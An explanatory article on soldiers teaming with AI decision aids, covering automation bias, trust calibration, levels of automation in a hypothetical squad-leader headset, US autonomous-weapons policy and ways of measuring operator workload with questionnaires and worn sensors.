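# Human-machine teaming in combat: operator overload, trust calibration and over-reliance on AI direction

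## What it means to fight alongside an AI system

In human-machine teaming, people and automated systems share a task and depend on each other's output. In combat, the task may be finding a target, choosing a route across a field or flying a drone, and machines have been doing a growing share of such work for some eighty years. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, traces this growth from the Norden bombsight of the Second World War, which calculated when to release a bomb, through the laser-guided bombs of the Vietnam War, to the kits of the late 1990s that steered a bomb to coordinates the operator entered. Each of these took over some aiming or calculation, whereas image-recognition software takes over part of the job of identifying what is in view.

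Much of the newer software is decision support, which turns data into information or recommendations that a person may accept or reject. General James Rainey, then commander of US Army Futures Command, made the usual case for it in a foreword to Wright, Miklaucic and Veazie's collection *Human, Machine, War* (2025). He wrote that armies should "offload risk and work to machines" so that people are free to exercise judgement and decide when to use lethal force. The argument assumes that people who have handed over the work still have the attention and knowledge of the scene they need to exercise judgement, but sometimes they do not.

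### Three relations between soldier and machine

An infantry squad leader in charge of eight soldiers might wear a headset that labels the people and vehicles she sees, suggests routes and relays her spoken orders to two small drones. As her squad approaches a farm, she tells one drone to look behind the barn. A label reading "hostile vehicle" appears over a truck in the yard, and a green line marks a suggested route along a ditch to the left of the house. Meanwhile, she is listening to the radio and keeping track of where her soldiers are.

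The soldier commands the machine when she sends the drone behind the barn. The machine advises her when it shows the label and the green line, since she can act on them or ignore them. If a planning system has assigned the ditch to her squad, the machine directs her, because she would have to account for going any other way. The green line may look exactly the same on her display in both cases.

Most military writing on the subject describes the first relation. The defence analyst Paul Scharre named it "centaur warfighting", after the creature with a man's head and a horse's body. *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (Sparrow and Henschke, 2023) summarises his argument that machines are good at handling large amounts of data, reacting fast and striking precisely, while people cope better with the unexpected and with moral judgement, so in most cases a team of both will beat either alone. One of his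 examples is a US gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. It could engage without supervision, but doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces.

Sparrow and Henschke expect the opposite arrangement to prevail in many roles, with the machine as the head and the soldier as the body, like the minotaur of their title, which has a bull's head on a man's body. Robots cope badly with mud, rubble, doors and loading ammunition, while software can already fuse sensor feeds and rank targets, sometimes better than people can. The practical division of labour is therefore for the machine to plan and the human to do the physical work. Sparrow and Henschke point to Amazon's warehouses, where a handheld device tells workers what to collect and where to find it. An algorithm also chooses where goods are stored, so workers could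 not find them without the device. Those workers have lost both the authority and the ability to choose, because the information they would need is no longer in a form a person could use unaided.

They also describe how advice could turn into direction without anyone deciding that it should:

1. People tend to over-trust a system that has usually been right.
2. A headset that draws on many drones and sensors has a wider view than the soldier wearing it, so overruling it may really be a mistake.
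3. Past a certain level of performance, a soldier who overrules it puts her comrades at risk.
4. Its advice then acquires the psychological force of an order, and perhaps in time the institutional force of one.

Experiments support the first step. The second and third depend on how well the software performs against an enemy who is trying to fool it, and there is no evidence on that from warehouses. Even so, the argument gives designers a 

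way to check a system, by asking whether a soldier who departs from a recommendation is worse off for it. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that the gun system already fails this check, because an operator who almost never contradicts the machine is not leading the team, whatever doctrine requires.

These relations can also be nested. *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Rivet, a company developing glasses for the US Army, envisions a soldier commanding an AI agent that commands the robots and drones. Our squad leader would then command the agent, but the agent would also be advising her, because she would know what the drones had found only through its account.

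### Workload, awareness, trust and reliance

Workload is the share of a person's mental capacity that the current tasks take up. At the farm, the squad leader has to keep track of the radio, the drone, the labels and the positions of eight soldiers at once, and may lose track of one of them if another demand is added.

Situational awareness means knowing what is going on around you. The engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels that are now standard. The first is noticing, as when a squad leader sees a truck. The second is understanding, as when she grasps that the truck is parked to cover a gate. The third is foreseeing what comes next, here that anyone who uses the gate will come under fire. An AI system's label on an object helps mainly with the first level and provides part of the second, so a soldier can have every object in view correctly labelled and still not know what is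 about to happen.

Trust is a belief about how well a system will perform, and reliance is acting on its output. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude that influences reliance but does not determine it. The squad leader may tell an interviewer that she doubts the labels and still point her rifle wherever they appear, because she has no time to check them. A questionnaire would record low trust even though she relied on the labels almost completely. Lee and See also note that reliance comes in degrees. For example, she might use a label only to decide where to look first.

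Automation bias is over-reliance on an automated system, and it takes two forms. A squad leader who treats a farmer's truck as hostile because the system labels it hostile commits an error of commission. If she walks past an armed man because no label appeared over him, that is an error of omission. Kahn's definition adds that the bias can persist despite contradictory evidence, so the squad leader could see hay bales in the back of the truck and still trust the label.

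Algorithm aversion is the rejection of correct advice from a machine when following it would have given a better result. For example, after seeing two false labels in the morning, a squad leader dismisses a true one in the afternoon and leads her squad into the line of fire. Lee and See use the older term "disuse" for roughly this failure and "misuse" for over-reliance. Aversion gets less attention than over-reliance in debates about military AI, perhaps because a soldier who overrules a machine appears to be exercising judgement. A single incident is often not enough to distinguish aversion from good judgement. Determining whether the squad leader's refusals help requires comparing many of her decisions with the known right answers.

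Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's reliability in the current conditions. Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *The more you know*, a study of automated driving, describe the ideal as trust that corresponds exactly to what the system can do and how it performs, with neither misuse nor disuse. Suppose, for illustration, that the headset correctly labels nine in ten vehicles of the types in its training data, but only six in ten improvised local ones. If the squad leader moves into a district where improvised vehicles are common and her trust stays the same, she now trusts the labels far too much. Even if her trust were well calibrated, she would know only how often the labels are wrong, and would still have to work out whether the label on a particular truck is correct.

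### How overload and over-reliance are linked

To check the AI's label on the truck, the squad leader must look at the truck, think about what a hostile vehicle would be doing there, and perhaps send a drone for another angle. This takes attention she also needs for the radio and her soldiers. When she has none left, the easiest thing she can do is accept the label. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experimental studies in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency towards automation occurs when people have several tasks at once, and manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. So an overloaded soldier can over-rely on a system that she does not especially trust. Training her to be more sceptical will achieve little if she has no time to check.

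Letting the machine do more can lighten a person's mental load, but Kahn observes that the tools that do this also invite people to hand over judgement they ought to keep. Someone who stops doing a task also gradually loses track of its state. Engineers call this being out of the loop, and they use the phrase more broadly than soldiers do. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley apply it to monitoring an automated system, watching for a critical event, and even accepting or rejecting what a computer does. The operator who approves each shot of the anti-rocket gun is "in the loop" in the language of military policy but out of it by Kaber and Endsley's account, because approving someone else's solution keeps a person less well informed than producing one.

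Satellite navigation shows the pattern in ordinary life. In a second foreword to the collection that Wright and colleagues edited, the historian Lawrence Freedman recalls that experienced drivers at first rejected the suggested routes and kept to the ones they knew. As the systems improved, drivers stopped keeping printed maps, and they are now more helpless than before when the screen goes dark. In war, the enemy tries to cause such failures, and Freedman cites the effort that both sides in Ukraine put into electronic warfare.

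The squad leader, for example, might be in a ditch after following the headset's green line for twenty minutes. Her workload has been low, but she has not been choosing the route, so she has only a vague idea of where the road is, and she has not thought about where she would take cover. If jamming then cuts off the headset, she has to find her position, work out what is happening around her and lead the squad, all at once and possibly under fire. The headset would still have passed a test that measured only her workload during those twenty minutes.

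Automating more therefore relieves overload but can worsen the loss of awareness, and automating less does the reverse. Some tasks are still better left to the computer. Kahn gives the example of catapult launches from aircraft carriers, where the US Navy instructs F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick because the flight computer sets the correct attitude and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilots still watch closely. But catapult launches are brief and much alike, so the Navy can know from past launches how well the computer handles them, whereas nobody has a comparable record for a particular farm on a particular day.

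### What is in use in late 2026

Headquarters already use AI targeting support in operations, but AI headsets for infantry are still prototypes. The US military's main targeting-support system is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for combining intelligence and speeding up targeting. A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all of its commands (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). Small drones and ground robots have also reached ordinary units, and officials of the Army's 2nd Cavalry Regiment now count operating them among the "new basics" of training (Stassis, *US soldiers must train on ‘new basics’ of unmanned systems, officials say*, 2026). *Anduril redesigns tech for Army’s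 Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that Army Rangers tried Anduril's prototype headset in August 2026, that tests of a changed design are due to begin in early 2027, and that a production contract is possible in fiscal 2028. Rivet says it has delivered 70 prototypes of its glasses. The squad leader at the farm therefore has equipment somewhat ahead of anything the US Army issues, though staff officers already work with recommendations of the kind she receives.

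### When the pair does better than the soldier alone

For anyone who has to design, test or approve such a system, the question is under what conditions soldier and machine together decide better than the soldier would alone. A little arithmetic shows what the answer depends on. Take the simplest case, in which the truck is either hostile or not. Let *h* be the chance that the squad leader judges it correctly by herself, and *m* the chance that the label is correct. Let *a* be the share of correct labels that she accepts, and *r* the share of wrong labels that she rejects. With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong label gives the right one, so the pair is right with probability

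*ma* + (1 − *m*)*r*

and the headset improves her decisions only if this exceeds *h*. The figures below are illustrative, and *h* is 80 per cent throughout.

| Situation | Labels correct (*m*) | Correct labels accepted (*a*) | Wrong labels rejected (*r*) | Pair is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar vehicles, time to check | 90% | 97% | 50% | 92% |
| Familiar vehicles, soldier averse to the labels | 90% | 70% | 90% | 72% |
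| Unfamiliar vehicles, time to check | 60% | 97% | 50% | 78% |
| Unfamiliar vehicles, soldier overloaded | 60% | 97% | 10% | 62% |

The headset helps only in the first row. In the third row, the squad leader catches half of the machine's errors but would still do slightly better without the headset. She would have to catch about 55 per cent to do as well with it as without it. In the fourth row, the software and the soldier are the same, but she has less attention to spare, and the pair's performance falls by another sixteen points.

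Real decisions are messier than this. Firing on a farmer and missing an ambush are not equally bad, and a quick answer that is usually right may be worth more than a slow one that is right more often. *h* also changes over time. A soldier who has relied on labels for a year may judge trucks less well without them than she did at the start. Anyone who then used her unaided score as the baseline would conclude that the headset had become more useful, when in fact her own judgment had become worse.

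## Deciding what the machine may inform, recommend or order

The headset at the farm does several jobs, and its designers can decide separately how much of each to automate. Most research on that choice uses a framework from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, which divides a task into four stages. At the farm they would look like this:

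1. Gathering information: pointing the drone's camera behind the barn and picking out a shape.
2. Analysing it: matching the shape against known vehicles and placing it on the map.
3. Choosing what to do: settling on the ditch as the way forward, or on the truck as a target.
4. Acting: flying the drone, walking the route or firing.

A machine can do much of the work at one stage and none at another. The degree of automation rises when the machine takes on later stages or does more within a stage. When choosing, for instance, software might list every option, narrow the list to a few, propose one, carry out its proposal once a person approves, or carry it out unless a person objects in time. These steps come from a ten-point scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles. In the upper half of the scale, the computer also acts on the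 choice. A headset that orders a squad leader along a ditch does not fit there, because the software chooses but the squad leader acts.

Labels are also hard to classify as analysis or recommendation. "Truck, two people, long metal object in the back" is analysis. "Hostile vehicle" adds a judgement about intent, which brings a soldier who expects to be shot at close to a decision to fire. A designer may classify both as analysis, but people are likely to respond to the second much as they would to a recommendation.

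### Four designs for one headset

The table lists four ways to build the headset, from least to most automated. The last column matters because an overloaded person often does nothing.

| Design | What the squad leader sees | What happens if she does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Status display | The truck, the people near it, and how long ago the drone saw them | The squad stays where it is |
| List of options | Three routes, with the time and the open ground on each | The squad stays where it is |
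| Single recommendation | A green line along the ditch | The squad stays where it is |
| Order with a veto | "Move to the ditch", with ten seconds to object | The plan goes ahead, and other squads move on the assumption that she is following it |

The status display leaves her free to use knowledge that the sensors don't capture. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a decision he made as a Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to engage, they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks that software which combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he opposes letting a machine make the lethal decision, because in close combat among civilians a soldier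 has to infer intent from context. His experience strongly supports a status display that flags disagreement between sources. It gives weaker support to his broader claim that AI "structurally cannot" replace human judgement in such combat, because human judgement failed in this case.

Correct information does not guarantee a correct decision. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output in favour of their own wrong judgement.

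A list of options does some of the squad leader's planning and leaves the choice to her. It takes longer to read than a single line on the ground, and she may not think of a route that the software left out. If the map shows a wall where there is now a gap, the list might not include the best route.

Speed is the main argument for a single recommendation. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with twenty people using the Maven system, matched the targeting performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than two thousand. But Maven also gathers and sorts the data, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the saving came from recommendations.

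An order with a veto suits decisions that a person cannot make in time, such as whether to shoot down an incoming rocket. It also suits plans that need several units to move together, because three squads crossing the same field cannot each choose their own route. But silence counts as consent, so if the squad leader is on the radio for the ten seconds she has to veto an order, it takes effect without her having read it.

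### What happens when the advice is wrong

Experimenters have compared such designs since about 1990, usually by giving some people facts and others a recommendation, and making the aid wrong part of the time. Crocoll and Coury did this in *Status or recommendation* (1990), where participants identified aircraft in a simulated air-defence task. Both kinds of aid helped about equally when they were right, but when they were wrong, people given a recommendation did worse than people given only status information.

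Sarter and Schroeder compared status and command displays for pilots in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (2001). Ice can build up on an aircraft's wings or on its tailplane, and the two call for nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who mistakes one for the other can make matters worse. Twenty-seven pilots each flew twenty simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that told them how to respond. Accurate information from either display improved their handling of the ice. Inaccurate information from either display made them do worse than the pilots with no aid. The loss was greatest with the command display and with the less familiar kind of icing, so the status display was the less risky of the two.

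The closest of these studies to the squad leader's work is *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman. Eighteen participants matched enemy targets with friendly units that could engage them, while also doing a second task. One aid organised the relevant information. Three others recommended engagements and left participants differing amounts of choice. The aids were right 80 per cent of the time in one condition and 60 per cent in the other. Reliable aid shortened decision times. In the 80 per cent condition, wrong advice from any of the three recommending aids reduced accuracy more than wrong output from the information aid did. In the 60 per cent condition, errors from both types reduced accuracy. Leaving participants some options did not remove the problem, so a list may not be a safe compromise.

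Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey pooled eighteen experiments from different fields in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but situational awareness and performance after a failure got worse. The harm was most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. On the headset, that is the step from the status display to the other three designs.

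This trade-off may not hold everywhere. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning found no such trade-off among professional operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator. Trained crews with many instruments and established procedures may have ways of noticing a failure that a participant with one screen lacks. A squad leader falls somewhere between the two, because she has professional training and a view of the ground but much less time than a control-room crew. In a more recent target-identification experiment by Kahn and colleagues, 236 West Point cadets showed less automation bias than comparable members of the public, which suggests that training could reduce the harm done by wrong advice. But the cadets were answering a survey, and nobody has yet run the pilots' experiment with infantry under realistic load.

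### How reliable a recommendation has to be

These results suggest a rough test for choosing between a status display and a recommendation. Let *p* be the share of occasions on which the aid is right. Suppose that replacing status information with a recommendation raises the squad leader's share of correct decisions by *g* when the aid is right, and lowers it by *c* when the aid is wrong. The recommendation gives more correct decisions overall if

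*pg* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*g* + *c*).

If, for example, a correct recommendation raises the operator's chance of deciding correctly by 6 percentage points and a wrong one lowers it by 30, the aid must be right more than 83 per cent of the time to help overall. If the harm from each decision lost to bad advice is three times the benefit from each one gained, the 30 counts as 90 and the threshold rises to about 94 per cent. This higher threshold for more harmful errors is one reason to let the aid recommend routes more readily than targets.

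The threshold also changes as the software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A better aid is wrong less often, but each error may do more damage because fewer people are looking for it. If *c* rose from 30 points to 50 in the unweighted example, the aid would have to be right 89 per cent of the time. A recommendation can still be worth giving if it is reliable enough, which is why the Navy came to have pilots keep their hands off the stick during catapult launches.

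The relevant *p* is the one for the conditions at hand. If the headset's recommendations were as reliable as its labels in the earlier example, right for nine in ten familiar vehicles but only six in ten improvised ones, they would clear the 83 per cent threshold in a district where most vehicles were familiar and fall well short of it where most were improvised. It would be safer for a commander to set the limit before the patrol, using test results for that area and those vehicles, than to rely on the headset to drop back to a status display in unfamiliar surroundings. The software would have to detect that its surroundings were unfamiliar, and it may give an equally high confidence score to a vehicle it has never seen.

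### Losing track when the machine chooses

The formula covers only decisions made while the aid is working. Automating a choice can also leave the squad leader less able to make the next one herself. In Endsley and Kiris's *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), participants made navigation decisions with differing amounts of help from an expert system, which then failed. Those who had worked with full automation took longer to decide after the failure. Before it, they had understood less of the situation, though their awareness of the basic facts had not suffered in the same way.

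Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations. People might stop monitoring, the automation might change the feedback they receive, or they might take in information passively because they no longer have to do anything with it. They concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause. Designers therefore cannot rely on showing the squad leader more of the ground along the ditch to keep her informed if none of her decisions depend on what she sees.

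In the experiment, the loss was smaller at intermediate levels of control, where people kept part of the choice. A designer could therefore have the soldier pick the next covered position while the software checks the distance and the open ground. This takes time and attention on every route, including the many on which the software would have been right, so it is worthwhile only where she may have to take over at short notice. Where the enemy jams signals, she could face that possibility for most of the patrol.

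### Sorting the decisions at the farm

Parasuraman and colleagues proposed judging a design first by its effects on the people using it, then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong outcome. Applying these criteria to the farm gives different answers for different decisions, even though they all appear on the same headset.

The drone can choose its own flight path behind the barn, because a poor path wastes only a minute and the squad leader can send it round again. Recommending a single route for the squad is reasonable if the map is recent and her soldiers are moving under cover. If they may have to cross open ground, she needs to see the alternatives and the reason for preferring one of them. For the truck, the display should give a description and the time of the last sighting, and mark where the sources disagree. It should not label the truck "hostile" unless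 tests with similar vehicles have shown that the label is reliable.

The evidence gives least support for having the system recommend whether to fire at the truck. A mistake is irreversible, the enemy is trying to fool the sensors, and the relevant fact may be something only the squad leader can see, such as a farmer loading hay. If a rocket is coming towards her, automatic firing that a person can stop is easier to defend, because human approval may come too late and the target is a machine. This holds only if the system can tell a rocket from everything else in the sky.

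### What US policy leaves to people

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is departmental policy, not statute, and binds the US armed forces and the rest of the department. Designers must make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the glossary does not define "appropriate". Subject to review, the directive permits autonomous weapon systems, which it defines as systems that can select and engage targets without further intervention once activated.

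Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. A Defense Department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The 2023 text contains no such requirement. Kahn regards the looser wording as deliberate and sensible because it covers the full range of systems and keeps people responsible for them, whereas requiring human control can add to the load on people already under stress.

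The directive does not apply if the drones connected to the squad leader's headset are unarmed, because it excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. If one drone is armed and fires only at targets she has selected, it is a "semi-autonomous" weapon. Its software may then find and identify potential targets, alert her to them, rank the ones she has selected and time the shot, all without special approval from senior officials. She may select a single target or a particular group, such as a certain formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model.

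If the drone picks the truck itself and fires unless she objects, it is still an autonomous weapon. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development. They review it again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The deputy secretary can waive both reviews if there is an urgent military need. Supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against equipment such as incoming rockets, including the anti-rocket gun in the previous section, are exempt.

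So the directive becomes much more demanding when a person's role changes from approving an action to vetoing it. In the experiments, the trouble started earlier, when a display went from describing the scene to recommending an action. A contractor could replace a list of facts about the truck with a flashing "engage" button and still have a semi-autonomous weapon, so long as the squad leader presses the button. The Department of Defense requires such a display to be readily understandable to trained operators and to give clear feedback on the system's status, and the services must certify that operators have the training to exercise judgement. None of these requirements determines whether the software should recommend a target at all. If the headset told the squad leader to fire her own rifle, the directive would probably not apply, because a rifle has no autonomy. The later section on optimisers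 covers who answers for such an order.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses how treating the whole chain of software, from finding a target to striking it, as a single weapon system could narrow this gap. That would require a new definition, and the department has had a chance to write one. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, required the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to ask the secretary what would protect soldiers if a quick revision shortened testing or limited human judgement. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the earlier policies, was less worried and told Breaking Defense that he saw more continuity than change. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The 90 days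 ran out in early September, so anyone seeking approval for a system should first confirm which version of the directive applies.

Congress could write some of this into law. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision that Senator Mark Kelly added to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority. It would bind the department only if Congress enacted it. Rules also work only if people follow them, and NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an October report in which a congressional watchdog found that military AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines.

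### What states have agreed with one another

The law of war binds states and soldiers whatever equipment they use, but it does not specify which of the four designs a headset may have. The newer international texts that deal with AI directly are weaker. The 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, is not legally binding. As Kahn and colleagues quote it, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits, make "context-informed judgments" and reduce the risk of automation bias. This applies to decision support as well as weapons, so it covers the squad leader's headset, which the US directive may not. But its remedy for automation bias is training, and the trained pilots in the icing experiment still did worse with a wrong command than with no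 aid.

A United Nations group of governmental experts has been negotiating over autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its provisional text of May 2025 called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". These could include changes to displays as well as training, but the draft was not binding. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March that international forums still had no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

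Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the matter in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, reported that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement. The Chinese account, which Catherine Thorbecke quoted in *The AI arms race has a new front*, was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither version specifies what the person has to do. A squad leader who studies the truck and chooses to fire is involved in the decision, but a generous reading would also include one who was talking on the radio during the ten seconds allowed for objections.

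## Measuring a soldier's workload, and what worn sensors can add

A ten-second veto is useful only if the squad leader has attention to spare when the ten seconds begin. Her performance may not show whether she does. Vogl, O'Brien and St. Onge (2025) explain in *One size does not fit all* that performance can stay level while workload climbs, up to a "redline" where it breaks down. Two squad leaders may therefore cross the same field equally well when one has half her capacity free and the other is about to miss the next radio call. A tester has to measure something besides performance to tell them apart.

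### Ratings, second tasks and frozen simulations

The usual instrument is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. When the task is over, the squad leader rates six things from 0 to 100:

- mental demand, or how much thinking and deciding the task took
- physical demand
- temporal demand, or how rushed she felt
- performance, on a reversed scale, so that a sense of failure raises the score
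- effort
- frustration

In the original version, she then weights the six scales by comparing them in pairs, but many researchers just average the ratings. If her ratings were 80, 60, 90, 40, 70 and 50, her average would be 65. That score means little alone, but a tester can use it to compare two displays on the same patrol. The tester should still look at each scale, because a headset that cut mental demand by 20 points and raised frustration by 20 would leave the average unchanged.

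Soldiers give these ratings after the event, so one score covers both the worst three minutes of an hour-long patrol and the other fifty-seven. Diarra, Theurel and Paty (2025), in *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation*, also list social desirability among the biases. A squad leader may not want to tell her superiors that she was struggling. Shorter scales allow more frequent ratings. Vogl and colleagues used the Crew Status Survey, a single rating from 1 to 7, where 5 means "barely enough time" and 7 means that essential tasks went undone. But every rating interrupts the work, and people are most likely to skip one when they are busiest. In field trials of a robot swarm, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, asked the operator for ratings about every ten minutes.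 On one shift, they missed the only rating due during a period of high workload because of a distraction.

A secondary task measures a person's spare capacity during their main work. The tester first gives the squad leader a small job by itself, such as pressing a button whenever she hears a tone, and records her speed and accuracy. She then repeats it while using the headset. The more slowly she responds, or the more tones she misses, the less spare capacity she has while using it. *An outdoor dual-task study on cognitive-motor interference during exoskeleton-assisted walking* used this method outside the laboratory. People gave fewer correct responses while walking in a powered exoskeleton than while walking without one or sitting down. They improved between the first and third trials with the exoskeleton, so a tester who measures only a soldier's first hour with new equipment may overestimate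 how much capacity it takes up.

Under fire, a sensible squad leader would ignore the tones, so her score would reflect her priorities as well as her capacity. A task she already does, such as answering routine radio calls, would be less artificial, but these calls come too rarely to detect short peaks in workload.

Neither method shows whether she knows what is going on. For that, Endsley devised the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, which works in a simulator:

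1. Experts list what a squad leader needs to know at each stage of the mission.
2. The tester stops the simulation at a moment she cannot predict and blanks the displays.
3. She answers questions at each of Endsley's three levels, such as where her soldiers are, what the truck is covering, and what will happen if the squad uses the gate.
4. The tester compares her answers with the simulator's record and restarts the mission.

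SAGAT requires testers to freeze the action, which they cannot do in a real firefight or a live exercise with drones in the air. Outdoors, they also need an independent record of where everyone was, which a simulator provides automatically. Because SAGAT depends on memory, a soldier gets no credit for facts she could have found by glancing at the map. An observer can instead ask her a question over the radio and time the answer while the action continues, but this adds another demand on her attention.

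### What worn sensors pick up

Sensors can record signs of workload continuously, without the squad leader having to answer questions. *Non-Invasive Physiological Metrics for Cognitive Load Assessment in Training and Operational Contexts* (Alsanousi and Prabhu, 2026) reviews 37 sources on these signs. The table draws mainly on that review, and on Diarra and colleagues for voice.

| Signal | Sensor | Usual change as mental load rises | What else changes it |
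|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-rate variability | Chest strap | Gaps between beats become more even | Exertion, heat, breathing, fear |
| Pupil size | Camera facing the eye | Pupil widens | Light, direction of gaze |
| Eye movement | Camera facing the eye | Longer fixations, fewer blinks at first | Layout of the scene, fatigue |
| Electrical brain activity (EEG) | Electrodes on the scalp or in the ear | More slow "theta" activity at the front of the head | Muscle activity, head and body movement |
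| Blood oxygen in the brain (fNIRS) | Near-infrared light on the forehead | More oxygenated blood in the prefrontal cortex | Head movement, poor contact, thick hair |
| Voice | Microphone | Louder, higher and faster speech | Background noise, stress, fatigue |

Heart-rate variability is the easiest of these to collect in the field. A common measure is the root mean square of successive differences, or RMSSD. Suppose four successive gaps between heartbeats last 800, 840, 790 and 830 milliseconds. The differences are 40, −50 and 40, and their squares average 1,900, so the RMSSD is the square root of 1,900, or about 44 milliseconds. Under mental load, the nerve that slows the heart at rest becomes less active, so the heart beats faster and the gaps vary less.

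EEG is a more direct measure of mental work. A meta-analysis that Alsanousi and Prabhu cite found that load raised theta activity by about two thirds of a standard deviation, and that the signal was best at the front of the head. But the electrodes also pick up the much stronger electrical activity of muscles. Voice is convenient to measure because the squad leader already wears a microphone, but she will also raise her voice to be heard over a machine gun, which could be mistaken for a sign of high workload.

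Some signals may stop rising even as workload continues to increase. In *fNIRS, EEG, ECG, and GSR reveal an effect...*, Dybvik, Erichsen and colleagues (2025) had thirty people play Tetris at different difficulties and found that measured load increased only up to a point. Alsanousi and Prabhu note that activity in the prefrontal cortex may even fall at very high workload, perhaps because people tire or give up. Software that treats a stronger signal as a heavier load could classify an overwhelmed soldier as relaxed.

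### Accuracy at a desk and on the move

Vogl and colleagues, at the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, recorded heart signals and pupil size from three civilian members of the research team, who each spent between seven and eleven hours on a desktop simulator with a joystick and mouse. Their software distinguished high from low task demand with 70.5 per cent accuracy. This test left out the middle four of ten difficulty levels, which are the hardest to classify. The software also distinguished trials that participants rated as hard from those they rated as easier, with 80.4 per cent accuracy. Models fitted to one person were on average 13 per cent more accurate than models trained on all three, so an army might have to calibrate a detector for each soldier.

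*Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation*, a review from September 2026, lists higher figures, including 91.67 per cent accuracy for workload from EEG in live flight and 95.56 per cent for telling high from low stress in 32 pilots, using heart and breathing signals during simulated combat flights. The review treats such results as proofs of concept, partly because of leakage between training and test data. If recordings from the same pilot on the same day appear in both, the software may partly be recognising the pilot or the day.

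Accuracy tends to fall outside such settings. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* describes 95 per cent accuracy in classifying drivers' workload from skin conductance, heart and breathing signals together. It contrasts this with a study of more than 90 hours of one person's daily life, in which skin conductance alone scored 63 per cent on a measure where guessing would score 50. The second study also used fewer signals, so leaving the laboratory does not explain the whole drop.

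Movement also makes workload harder to measure with EEG. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* reports that EEG measurements of workload in people who were exercising stayed less accurate than is usual for people sitting still, even after standard clean-up. In *Adaptive Filtering for Improved EEG-Based Mental Workload Assessment of Ambulant Users*, Rosanne, Albuquerque and colleagues (2021) used an accelerometer to estimate how much of the signal came from movement and filtered that part out, which improved the workload estimates. However, their 48 participants were on a treadmill or an exercise bike, where movement is more regular than that of a squad leader who drops behind a wall, turns her head and runs.

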